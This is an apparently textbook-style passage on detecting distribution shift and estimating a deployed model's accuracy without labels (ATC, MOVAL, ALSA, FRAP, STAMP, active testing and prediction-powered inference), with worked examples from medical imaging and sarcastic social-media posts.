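5. If the features still differ, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs again as well. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, call it a mixed shift. Otherwise, call it a covariate shift alone.

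The method needs both tests because they detect different things. In the 2025 conference version, Roschewitz and colleagues report that, with 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, MMD detected every change in the mix of scanners or in the share of women, but only 65% of prevalence shifts. Averaged over the three kinds of change, MMD detected 88%, the output test 60%, and the two together nearly 100%. In the 2024 version, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women on X-rays. This is about the rate of false alarms, so the test was practically unable to detect these changes.

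The best features for detecting shifts came from self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, in this case by giving similar features to altered copies of the same image. A self-supervised network trained on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images. The pneumonia model's own features were worse at detecting changes in the share of women, probably because the model had learned to keep mainly information that helps identify pneumonia.

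The researchers tested the full method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by changing the proportions of diseases, scanners, sites or sexes in the target sample, and repeated each test 200 times. In the 2024 version, the reference sets had 2,000 X-rays, 1,000 retinal images or 1,000 mammography examinations of four images each. With 1,000 target images, that version correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 target images, or 250 mammography examinations, the 2025 version correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts.

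Misidentifying the type of shift can lead to a correction that makes a model's predictions worse. The researchers raised one scanner's share of the PadChest images from 40% to 90%, then applied a correction meant for prevalence shifts. The correction made the model's probabilities less accurate.

Mixed shifts may be the hardest to identify because a new scanner can distort the prevalence estimate in step 2. In step 4, a real difference between scanners may not reach significance if the sample is small, and the method would then classify the shift as a change in prevalence alone. The method also has no category for concept shift or annotation shift. The researchers made every shift by resampling existing collections, so we don't know how well the method would work when a hospital's scanners, patients and protocols all differ at once.

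### Alarms about harmless changes

A test can correctly detect a change in the inputs that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles and gave it photographs from the opposite side. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same population. The images that the domain classifier identified as most distinctive included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. This difference didn't reduce accuracy either.

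*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found the same problem with models for tables of data. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, accuracy fell by less than the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. MMD and four other general detectors still recognised the shift with an AUC of at least 0.9.

A change of modality is an extreme case. A domain classifier would soon learn to tell X-rays from MRI scans without error, giving the maximum proxy A-distance of 2. *MID* (2026) measured a different distance, using scans of six abdominal organs together with their outlines. New CT scans from the reference collection were 0.011 from the reference set, while MRI scans were 0.278 from it, about 25 times as far.

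Neither distance predicts how much accuracy a particular network will lose. In Chen and colleagues' tests, networks trained on MRI lost far more accuracy on CT scans of the heart than of the abdomen, though a classifier could presumably separate CT from MRI perfectly in both cases. Training on random contrast later removed most of the abdominal loss without making the original scans any more alike. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a detected shift "does not indicate how it affects the model".

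Evaluators can label a few target inputs to find out whether a detected shift harms the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the target images. But these inputs are the least typical of the source, so the model may do worse on them than on the target as a whole.

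Newer methods try to raise an alarm only if errors have increased. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. This works only while those predictions remain reliable in the new domain. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of true labels with labels produced by another model. It calculates a lower bound on the current error and raises an alarm when this exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The true labels let it limit the rate of false alarms without assumptions about the kind of shift.

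### When the inputs look the same

Tests on unlabelled data can also stay silent while a model fails, because a concept shift need not change the inputs.

Suppose 10% of posts about a phone company contain "thanks for the update", and 95% of these are sincere. After a faulty update, the phrase is just as common, but only 30% of the posts that contain it are sincere. A sentiment classifier that labels all of them positive loses 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 6.5 percentage points of accuracy. If nothing else about the posts has changed, a domain classifier will still be about 50% accurate, MMD will be close to zero, and the sentiment classifier's outputs will have the same distribution as before, no matter how many unlabelled posts are collected.

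In practice, customers would probably also mention crashes or lost photos more often, and a test might detect those words. The company would then know that the posts had changed, but it could easily conclude that customers were discussing a new topic and miss that their thanks had become ironic.

Annotation shift can be just as invisible, as it was when Ianatchkova changed only the grading rule for hip X-rays.

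## Estimating target accuracy without labels

A test for distribution shift can show that a hospital's scans differ from the source data, but not how many of the model's answers will be wrong. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled target inputs. For example, a company could use its review classifier on social media posts only if the estimated accuracy is above 85%.

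### One sentence, two communities

No method can reliably estimate target accuracy without labels for every shift. Suppose two online communities each write the same 100 posts about an app, and 40 of the posts read "Great, another update". The first community likes updates and means it, while the second is tired of them and means the opposite. A classifier trained on reviews labels all 40 posts positive and gets 54 of the other 60 right in both communities. Its accuracy is 94% in the first community and 54% in the second.

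An estimator receives the same source data, classifier and 100 posts in both cases, so it must return the same number. If it returns 94%, its estimate is 40 points too high for the second community. The safest estimate is 74%, which is off by 20 points in both cases. Collecting more unlabelled posts wouldn't help.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that unlabelled data can't determine a model's accuracy without further assumptions. Every method therefore replaces the missing labels with an assumption, and its estimates can be badly wrong when that assumption fails.

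### Average confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the highest is the model's confidence in its answer. If a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is therefore the model's average confidence on the target inputs. This assumes that confidence still matches accuracy in the target domain.

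Neural networks tend to be overconfident even in the source domain, so developers often correct the networks' confidence first. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores, called logits, by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and logits of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95%. Dividing both logits by 2 lowers it to 82%. Developers choose the constant using labelled source examples.

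Another correction, the difference of confidences, starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{source accuracy} - (\text{source confidence} - \text{target confidence}).$$

This allows for some overconfidence, but it assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does.

The pneumonia model that relied on a metal marker violates both assumptions. At the source hospital, its accuracy and average confidence were both 95%. At the target hospital, its average confidence was 91%. Both methods would therefore estimate 91% accuracy, but its true accuracy was 50%.

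### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts confident answers instead of averaging their confidence. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of held-out reviews:

1. Find the confidence threshold that leaves 10% of the reviews below it, to match the 10% error rate. Say this threshold is 0.80.
2. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled posts. If 28% of them fall below it, the estimated error is 28% and the estimated accuracy is 72%.

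The other two methods can give very different estimates from the same outputs. Suppose that, in both domains, confidence averages 97% above the threshold and 67% below it. Average confidence is then 94% on reviews and 89% on posts. The first method would take that 89% as its accuracy estimate. The difference of confidences would subtract the 5-point drop in confidence from the 90% accuracy on reviews, giving 85%.

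ATC does not require every answer below the threshold to be wrong. Some confident answers are wrong and some unconfident ones are right, and the estimate is correct if these two groups are the same size:

$$\text{ATC estimate} - \text{true accuracy} = \Pr(\text{confident and wrong}) - \Pr(\text{unconfident and right}).$$

ATC sets its threshold so that, on the reviews, the classifier is confidently wrong as often as it is unconfident but right, perhaps on 4% of the texts each. Its accuracy estimate for the posts is correct only if these two shares are equal there too. If both are 8%, the true accuracy is 72%, which matches the estimate. But suppose sarcasm is common, so the classifier is confidently wrong about 30% of the posts and still unconfident but right about 8%. Its accuracy is then 72 − 30 + 8 = 50%, while the estimate remains 72%.

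*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker assumption to get a lower bound on the error instead of an estimate. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is the share of target answers that are unconfident, minus the share of source answers that were unconfident but right. In this example, it is 28% − 4% = 24%, which is below the true error in both versions (28% and 50%). The bound can therefore justify an alarm, but a low value doesn't show that a model is safe. It can fail if the model becomes unconfident about many target inputs that it still gets right.

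### Agreement between models

*Accuracy on the line* (Miller et al., 2021) reported a strong correlation between models' accuracy in the source domain and in the target domain. When one is plotted against the other, the points often fall close to a straight line. Anyone who knew the line could use it to estimate a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding the line this way requires target labels.

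Baek and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Agreement-on-the-line* (2022), using the rate at which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Suppose two review classifiers agree on 90% of reviews and 80% of posts, while another pair agrees on 80% of reviews and 65% of posts. On the line through these two results, a one-point drop on reviews corresponds to a 1.5-point drop on posts. Applying the same line to accuracy, a classifier with 86% accuracy on reviews would have an estimated accuracy of 80 − 1.5 × (90 − 86) = 74% on posts. In practice, evaluators would use more than two pairs and often transform the percentages first so that the results fit a line better.

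This method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. If every classifier learned from sincere reviews that "thanks" is praise, they will agree on a sarcastic "thanks" and all be wrong. The method also requires several models, and a hospital may have bought only one.

The correlation between source and target accuracy can also be weak. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) ranked 44 chest X-ray models by their AUC on the NIH collection and compared this ranking with those on other collections. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 to 0.89 on three collections but only 0.29 on a fourth, RSNA. One likely reason is that the RSNA test covers only pneumonia, while the NIH score averages 14 findings.

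Zech and colleagues varied how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals and found that the better a network did at those hospitals, the worse it did at Indiana. The exact ranking at Indiana is uncertain because it had few cases, but one would expect the ranking to reverse when the best source models rely most on a shortcut.

### Confidence and the spread of predictions

ATC's performance varies greatly between tasks. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve measures that don't need target labels. The rank correlation between ATC's estimates and true accuracy was 0.99 for ImageNet classifiers tested on newly collected photographs, but 0.11 for 45 models that detect tumours in tissue slides. For the difference of confidences, the correlation on the slides was 0.05.

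Results also depended on the type of network. Across many corrupted versions of ImageNet, ATC scores explained 98% of the variation in accuracy for three of the networks but 41% for ConvNeXt.

Deng and colleagues got better results by combining confidence with the spread of predictions over the classes. A classifier that confidently labels nearly every post positive, for example, has high confidence but low spread. Their best measure was the nuclear norm, a number calculated from the table of all output probabilities. It is high when predictions are both confident and varied. Its rank correlation on the tissue slides was 0.77.

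To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, evaluators must fit a line relating it to accuracy on datasets with known labels, such as artificially corrupted source images, and assume that the target follows the same line. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by training an estimator on many models whose accuracy under various shifts is already known. The estimator then has to work for new models and shifts that may not resemble those it was trained on.

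Using the spread of predictions also requires an assumption about how common each class is. In Deng and colleagues' tests, measures that combined confidence and spread became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence and the difference of confidences continued to track accuracy well. If a model moves from reviews that are 80% positive to posts that are 20% positive, the ratio in the posts is 0.25, which is below that threshold. A classifier that correctly labelled most of the posts negative could get a low score for spread.

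### Estimating F1, AUC and single pixels

Accuracy alone isn't very informative when a disease is rare, so Li and colleagues built MOVAL, a tool that also estimates F1, sensitivity, precision and AUC. It corrects confidence separately for each predicted class, because a model trained mostly on healthy patients tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts a rare disease. A single correction can make overall confidence match accuracy without fixing either error.

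MOVAL then uses the corrected probabilities in place of the missing labels. Suppose a network marks 10 pixels as tumour, with a corrected probability of 0.8 each, and gives the other 90 pixels a tumour probability of 0.02. The expected number of correctly marked pixels is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the expected size of the tumour is 8 + 90 × 0.02 = 9.8 pixels. The estimated Dice score is

$$\frac{2 \times 8}{10 + 9.8} = 0.81.$$

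The same probabilities also give a map of the pixels that a radiologist should check. But the calculation assumes that the correction learned from source scans still works on target scans. If a network trained on CT confidently outlines the wrong organ on MRI, the estimated Dice score will still be high.

The tests covered three classification tasks and three tasks that involved outlining structures on MRI, with both artificial and real changes in data source. In one test, a network trained on one collection of skin images classified images from seven others. MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for standard ATC and 20.8 for uncorrected average confidence.

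On MRI scans of the heart, MOVAL's Dice estimates were off by 3.4 points, compared with 7.1 for the best earlier method. For the prostate and stroke lesions together, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with 16.1.

Some of the other estimates are too imprecise for most decisions. Across the three classification tasks, MOVAL's average error was 8 points for AUC, 15 for F1 and 24 for precision. These errors were all smaller than the best earlier method's, but when MOVAL estimates a precision of 70%, the true precision could easily be 46% or 94%. Li and colleagues recommend confirming precision on a modest labelled sample if the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed.

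Label imbalance also remains a problem. In one test, the network had trained on ten classes of very unequal size, and the target contained only the two rarest. Correcting each class separately reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large. Deng and colleagues found confidence more robust to imbalance, but only their test sets were imbalanced. In this test, the training set was also imbalanced, which can distort the confidence scores.

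MOVAL averages three estimation methods, and Li and colleagues chose a different combination for each task and measure. A hospital with a new task would have to choose a combination without target labels, so its estimates could have larger errors than those in the paper.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner, protocol or site. They advise against relying on it if the labelling rule or the patient population has changed, although a hospital may not know whether either has. All the tests on scans were between MRI datasets, so similarly small errors can't be assumed for a change from X-ray to MRI. MOVAL calculates confidence in several ways, and strong disagreement between them can indicate that the shift is too severe.

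### Using the raw scores

Converting logits to probabilities discards information. Logits of 5 and 2 give the same 95% confidence as logits of 3 and 0, even if the model is right more often with one pair than with the other. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates accuracy directly from the logits.

Their method places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled source examples. Training adjusts the anchors so that some raise the estimated chance that a nearby answer is right and others lower it. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over the target inputs. If a target input's logits are far from every anchor, the method assumes the model is guessing, which with ten classes means a 10% chance of being right. For all other inputs, it assumes answers with the same logits are right equally often in both domains.

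The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs:

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Corrupted photographs of 100 classes | 9.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
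| Office objects from other image sources | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 7.8 |

ALSA did much better than the others on the last two rows, but ATC was better on two kinds of photograph. ATC had the largest average error of the four on the office objects, about 42 points. A method's record on mild shifts is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability on larger ones.

The Amazon test used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. ATC's results varied so much between the three runs that one of them must have been off by about 15 points. A company that trained a single classifier could not tell whether its run was good or bad.

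Both domains in this test were Amazon reviews, and even plain average confidence estimated accuracy to within 4 points. The results are therefore weak evidence about a move from reviews to social media, where new slang and sarcasm can change how often a confident answer is right. ALSA's extra information wouldn't help with the two communities either, because their posts produce identical logits.

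### Borrowing evidence from a foundation model

All the methods that use only a model's own outputs can fail when the model is confidently wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tried to reduce this problem by adding a second opinion from a foundation model such as CLIP. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

1. Run both models on the unlabelled target images.
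2. Rescale the foundation model's probabilities so that they are as close as possible to those of the model under test.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Score how well the tested model's output matches this average, then apply a threshold chosen on labelled source images, as in ATC.

Suppose the tested model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. If the foundation model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted average is about 0.81 and 0.19. The score is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.75. If the foundation model instead gives "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.7, the score falls to 0.61. The tested model is equally confident in both cases, but the second score is more likely to fall below the threshold.

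This helps only if the foundation model is often right where the tested model is wrong. Across 18 image tests, FRAP's accuracy estimates with CLIP were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP was the most accurate method in six tests. On small photographs from ten classes with natural shifts, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 12.0 for ATC. But on handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, compared with only 2.0 for estimates based on average confidence.

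Much of FRAP's performance doesn't depend on the accuracy of the foundation model's outputs. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so CLIP was a poor substitute for an annotator on these tasks.

The rescaling in step 2 doesn't always help either. With another foundation model, SigLIP, a fixed scale gave an average error of 5.7 points, while FRAP's own rescaling gave 7.3. On medical scans, the estimate could be even less accurate if the foundation model was trained on few images from the target modality. Li and colleagues tested only images and left language to future work. For sentiment, a language model could serve as the foundation model, but it would need to recognise sarcasm that the classifier misses.

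### Ranking models without any target data

*STAMP* makes a stronger claim, that source images alone are enough to predict which models will do best elsewhere. Its score compares a model's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient with its outputs for X-rays of different patients:

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference, same patient}}{\text{average squared difference, different patients}}.$$

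If these averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.80. The idea is that a reliable model should respond to the patient's condition, which often persists between visits, and ignore small changes in how staff took the image. But shortcuts can persist too, such as the patient's sex, the ward, the scanner or a chest drain.

Mahbub and Biswas, the two researchers behind the method, tested it on the same 44 chest X-ray models. The scores don't estimate accuracy but only rank the models. The table shows the rank correlation with AUC on each target collection:

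| Ranking method | VinDr | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on labelled source images | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |
| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
| ATC | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.402 | 0.229 | 0.380 |

A hospital with labelled source images could therefore rank these models about as well by their source AUC. STAMP does add some information, because among models with similar source AUC, those with higher STAMP scores still tended to have higher AUC on VinDr (correlation 0.55). Mahbub and Biswas also report rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for 27 ImageNet models on five sets of photographs.

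On RSNA, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.66 when they recalculated STAMP using only the models' pneumonia outputs. A fair comparison would restrict the source AUC to pneumonia as well. In the discussion, they also credit ATC and agreement with a small advantage on MIMIC-CXR, but STAMP is far ahead of both in the paper's own results.

The theory offers little support for the medical results. Mahbub and Biswas derive an approximate upper limit on the target error, whose first term is 4 × (1 − STAMP)/STAMP. The highest STAMP score among their chest X-ray models was about 0.805, which makes this term 0.97 before the formula adds anything for the shift. The limit is therefore about 97% or more for all of these models, which makes it almost useless for estimating their error.

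A score calculated only from source images also ranks models the same way for every target. If one model works better with one hospital's scanner and a second works better with another's, STAMP will rank them wrongly for one of the two hospitals.

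## Testing on labelled target examples before deployment

Every method of estimating a model's accuracy without labels relies on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm. Labelled examples from the target domain make that assumption unnecessary. A few hundred are enough for a rough estimate of overall accuracy, but measuring accuracy on rare cases, such as sarcastic posts, takes a more carefully designed test.

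### Planning the test

Evaluators should first write down which inputs the model will receive and who will act on its answers. A phone company might classify every English post that mentions its products, for a weekly report to its support team. A hospital might outline hearts on scans from both of its MRI machines, with a radiologist correcting each outline. If the hospital then tests only scans from the newer machine, the result won't apply to the older one.

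The sample should be random and cover several months, because 400 posts from one week may mostly concern one faulty update. People then label the sample by the target domain's standard, without seeing the model's answers, which could influence them. The company might label each post by what its author meant, with separate labels for neutral and mixed posts.

Comparing the result with the source score shows how far accuracy has fallen. To help judge whether the model is worth using, evaluators can also compare it with a simple baseline trained on target data. If a bag-of-words classifier trained on 500 labelled posts beats the review classifier, the company has little reason to deploy the review classifier. Evaluators should also break the results down by subgroup, such as scanner, age group or variety of English.

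Labelled examples used to adjust a model can't also be used to test it fairly. Rafferty and Rajan left each network's thresholds as they were set on the source data, because hospitals can rarely recalibrate them. A hospital with 400 labelled images could use 100 of them to choose new thresholds, but should then report the model's score on the other 300.

### How many labels a test needs

If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and evaluators label $n$ random examples, the measured accuracy will be within

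$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

of the true one about 95% of the time. At 85% accuracy, this margin is ±7 percentage points with 100 labels and ±3.5 with 400.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent. One collection of skin images used in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) has 33,126 images from 2,056 patients, or about 16 per patient. A model that fails on one image of a patient may fail on the others too, so 400 images from 25 patients are less informative than one image from each of 400 patients.

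The company should set its pass mark before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the model scores. It might require the whole 95% confidence interval for accuracy to lie above 80%, which means the classifier would need to get 87 of 100 posts right, or 335 of 400. A classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would pass about one time in three with 100 labels and 78% of the time with 400.

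When evaluators compare a model with a baseline, both should classify the same examples. Suppose the review classifier gets 340 of 400 posts right and the baseline gets 320, a difference of 5 points. If each classified a separate sample, the margin of error on that difference would be ±5.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If both classified the same posts, and only the review classifier was right on 40 of them and only the baseline on 20, the margin would be ±3.8 points, which is smaller than the difference.

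Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured this effect with human ratings of translation systems. Treating two systems' ratings as if they came from separate inputs raised the variance of the estimated difference in all six datasets, with the average increase ranging from 16% to 181%.

### Oversampling rare cases

If 10% of the 400 posts are sarcastic, only 40 are available for measuring accuracy on sarcasm. If the model classifies 40% of those correctly, the margin of error is ±15 points, so its true accuracy could be from 25% to 55%. A random sample would need about 2,000 labelled posts to reduce this margin to ±7 points.

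The company could instead label 200 sarcastic and 200 literal posts. If the classifier gets 40% of the sarcastic posts and 90% of the literal ones right, the plain average is 65%. That is too low because half the sample is sarcastic, compared with 10% of real posts. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85%. The margin of error is about ±7 percentage points for sarcastic posts and ±3.8 overall, the latter only slightly wider than before.

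Nobody knows which posts are sarcastic until someone labels them, but a language model can do a rough sort first. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 posts as possibly sarcastic, and annotators label a random 200 of the flagged posts and a random 200 of the other 9,000. Each labelled post then represents 5 posts in the first group or 45 in the second, and is weighted by that number. This inverse-probability weighting keeps the overall estimate unbiased even if the language model misses some sarcasm. However, each missed post that annotators find in the second group counts 45 times, which makes the estimate for sarcasm less precise.

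The best way to divide the labels depends on which figure matters most. Classical Neyman allocation minimises the overall margin by giving each group labels in proportion to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate version to language models. For the company, the exact rule would assign 339 labels to literal posts and 61 to sarcastic ones. This lowers the overall margin to ±3.1 points but leaves a margin of ±12 points for sarcastic posts.

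### Letting a second model choose what to label

Active testing prioritises labelling the examples that a model probably gets wrong. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced a version in *Active Testing* that uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct label of every unlabelled example. The evaluator picks examples at random, with a higher chance for those where the surrogate's predictions suggest that the tested model has a large error, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

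For a pool of $N$ examples and $M$ labels, the estimated error is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{v_1 L_1 + v_2 L_2 + \cdots + v_M L_M}{M}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{(N-M)(1 - r_m q_m)}{(r_m - 1)\,r_m q_m}.$$

$L_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th labelled example, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $q_m$ is the probability the evaluator gave to picking that example, and $r_m$ is the number of unlabelled examples just before that pick. When $M$ is much smaller than $N$, the weight $v_m$ is close to $1/(Nq_m)$, so an example that was twice as likely to be picked counts about half as much.

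Suppose the surrogate flags the classifier's answers as doubtful on 2,000 of 10,000 posts. The classifier is wrong on 65% of these and 2.5% of the rest, so its true error rate is 15%. If each doubtful post is five times as likely to be picked, a sample of 100 labels will include about 56 doubtful posts, with 36 errors, and 44 others, with 1 error. The unweighted error rate in this sample is 37%. Weighting doubtful posts by about 0.36 and the others by about 1.8 corrects for the oversampling and gives (36 × 0.36 + 1 × 1.8)/100 ≈ 15%. The margin of error is about ±5 points, compared with ±7 for 100 randomly chosen labels. Random sampling would need about 210 labels to match it.

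The number of labels saved depends on how well the surrogate locates errors. If it learned from the same sincere reviews as the classifier, it will also read "thanks" literally, and the evaluator will rarely pick sarcastic posts. The estimate remains correct on average, but each sarcastic post that is picked has a large weight, so results vary more from one test to the next. Kossen and colleagues limit the weights by giving every example a minimum chance of being picked.

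The experiments show that it can help to use a surrogate that is a different kind of model from the one being tested. When a network trained on 250 images of clothing served as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, did better than every other surrogate tested on that task. With networks trained on full-sized image collections, active testing needed about a quarter of the usual number of labels on the simpler collections and about half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

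*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that needs less computation. Its surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it can be smaller than the model under test. On four text classification tasks, including sentiment in film reviews, this version lowered the squared error of the estimates by 32% in the median case. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels for the same error.

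Berrada and colleagues traced the poor results of one combination of models on the film reviews to wrong labels in the dataset. The evaluator rarely picks an example when both models are confident of an answer, but if the recorded label is wrong, picking that example adds a large, heavily weighted loss. Annotators should therefore recheck any surprising label before it enters the estimate.

### Correcting a model's judgements with human labels

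A company could also ask a language model to judge all 10,000 of the classifier's answers, but relying on those judgments alone is risky. Gao and colleagues used only an automatic judge's scores to calculate 95% confidence intervals for differences between translation systems. The intervals were narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small labelled sample to correct such a judge. If $f$ is the judge's verdict on an answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $Y$ is the human one, the estimated accuracy is

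$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - Y_i\bigr).$$

The first term is the judge's average over $N$ unlabelled posts, and the second is how much the judge overstates accuracy on $n$ labelled ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the classifier's answers on the 10,000 unlabelled posts. On 400 labelled posts, it accepts 91% while people accept 85%. The judge overstates accuracy by 6 points, so the estimate is 90% − 6% = 84%. Gao and colleagues' intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time with the corrected method.

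The correction is valid only if the labelled and unlabelled posts come from the same population. The company can't use labelled reviews to correct a judge of posts, because the judge may make different mistakes on reviews than on posts.

The number of labels this saves depends on the judge's mistakes. Suppose that, on the 400 labelled posts, the judge accepts 32 answers the annotators marked wrong and rejects 8 they marked right. The margin is then ±3.1 points, compared with ±3.5 for the 400 labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the judge's verdicts by a number $\lambda$ chosen from the data, so that a poor judge has less influence. In this example the best $\lambda$ is about two thirds, which reduces the margin to ±2.9.

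Chen, Guo and Li derive a rule of thumb for planning such a test. If unlabelled examples are plentiful, the share of labels saved is about $R^2$, the squared correlation between the predictions and the true values. In the example, the judge agrees with people on 90% of posts, but $R^2$ is only 0.31 because the judge misses more than half of the classifier's 60 errors, so the company would save about 30% of its labels.

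When a condition is rare, a model's predictions on unlabelled examples may barely reduce the number of labels needed. Chen, Guo and Li planned a study to detect a change of one percentage point in the prevalence of melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of the skin images. Even with 10,000 unlabelled images, predictions from a model with an AUC of 0.83 reduced the number of labels only from 1,334 to 1,296. Because melanoma was so rare, the model's $R^2$ was below 0.05 despite its AUC.

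Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A current language model judging an old review classifier may be such a case.

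Scoring classifiers against a judge's uncorrected labels can reverse their ranking. Suppose several two-class classifiers are right on every post the judge labels correctly, and on some that it labels incorrectly. Each of those extra correct answers counts as an error because it differs from the judge's, so the best classifier gets the lowest score.

A company that only needs to know whether a model passes can adjust the pass mark instead. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit $\alpha$ on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that the judge reports:

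$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

TPR is the share of errors that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of correct answers that it wrongly rejects. The judge in the example caught 28 of 60 errors (47%) and rejected 8 of 340 correct answers (2.4%). A 20% limit on the true error rate therefore corresponds to a limit of about 11% on the judge's rejection rate. The judge rejected 10% of the answers, so the classifier seems to pass. But 60 errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If the true catch rate is 34%, the limit falls to about 9% and the classifier fails.

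*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches by using a model's predicted labels to guess the loss on every example, then choosing examples for annotators to label where that guess is likely to be poor. On image classification and tabular data, its estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods with the same number of labels.

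### Writing tests for known weaknesses

A random sample measures how often a model fails, but may contain no example of a particular weakness. Behavioural tests check for one directly. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed CheckList, a method for writing such tests for language models. It has three types of test: a simple case with a known answer, a change that should leave the answer the same, and a change that should push the answer in a known direction. A company could start with these:

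| Type | Slang | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | "This pizza is bussin" should be positive | "Brilliant, the update deleted all my photos" should be negative |
| Same answer | "The sequel was mid" and "The sequel was mediocre" should get the same label | "Thanks for losing my luggage" should keep its label when "Thanks" becomes "Thank you so much" |
| Known direction | Adding "and the bass slaps" to "The headphones are fine" should not make the output less positive | Adding "and now my phone won't turn on" to "Great, another update" should make the output less positive |

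Replacing "pizza" or "luggage" with other words turns each item into dozens. Each sarcastic item also needs a sincere counterpart, such as "Brilliant, the update restored all my photos". Without these counterparts, a model that labelled every enthusiastic post negative would pass the known-answer test for sarcasm.

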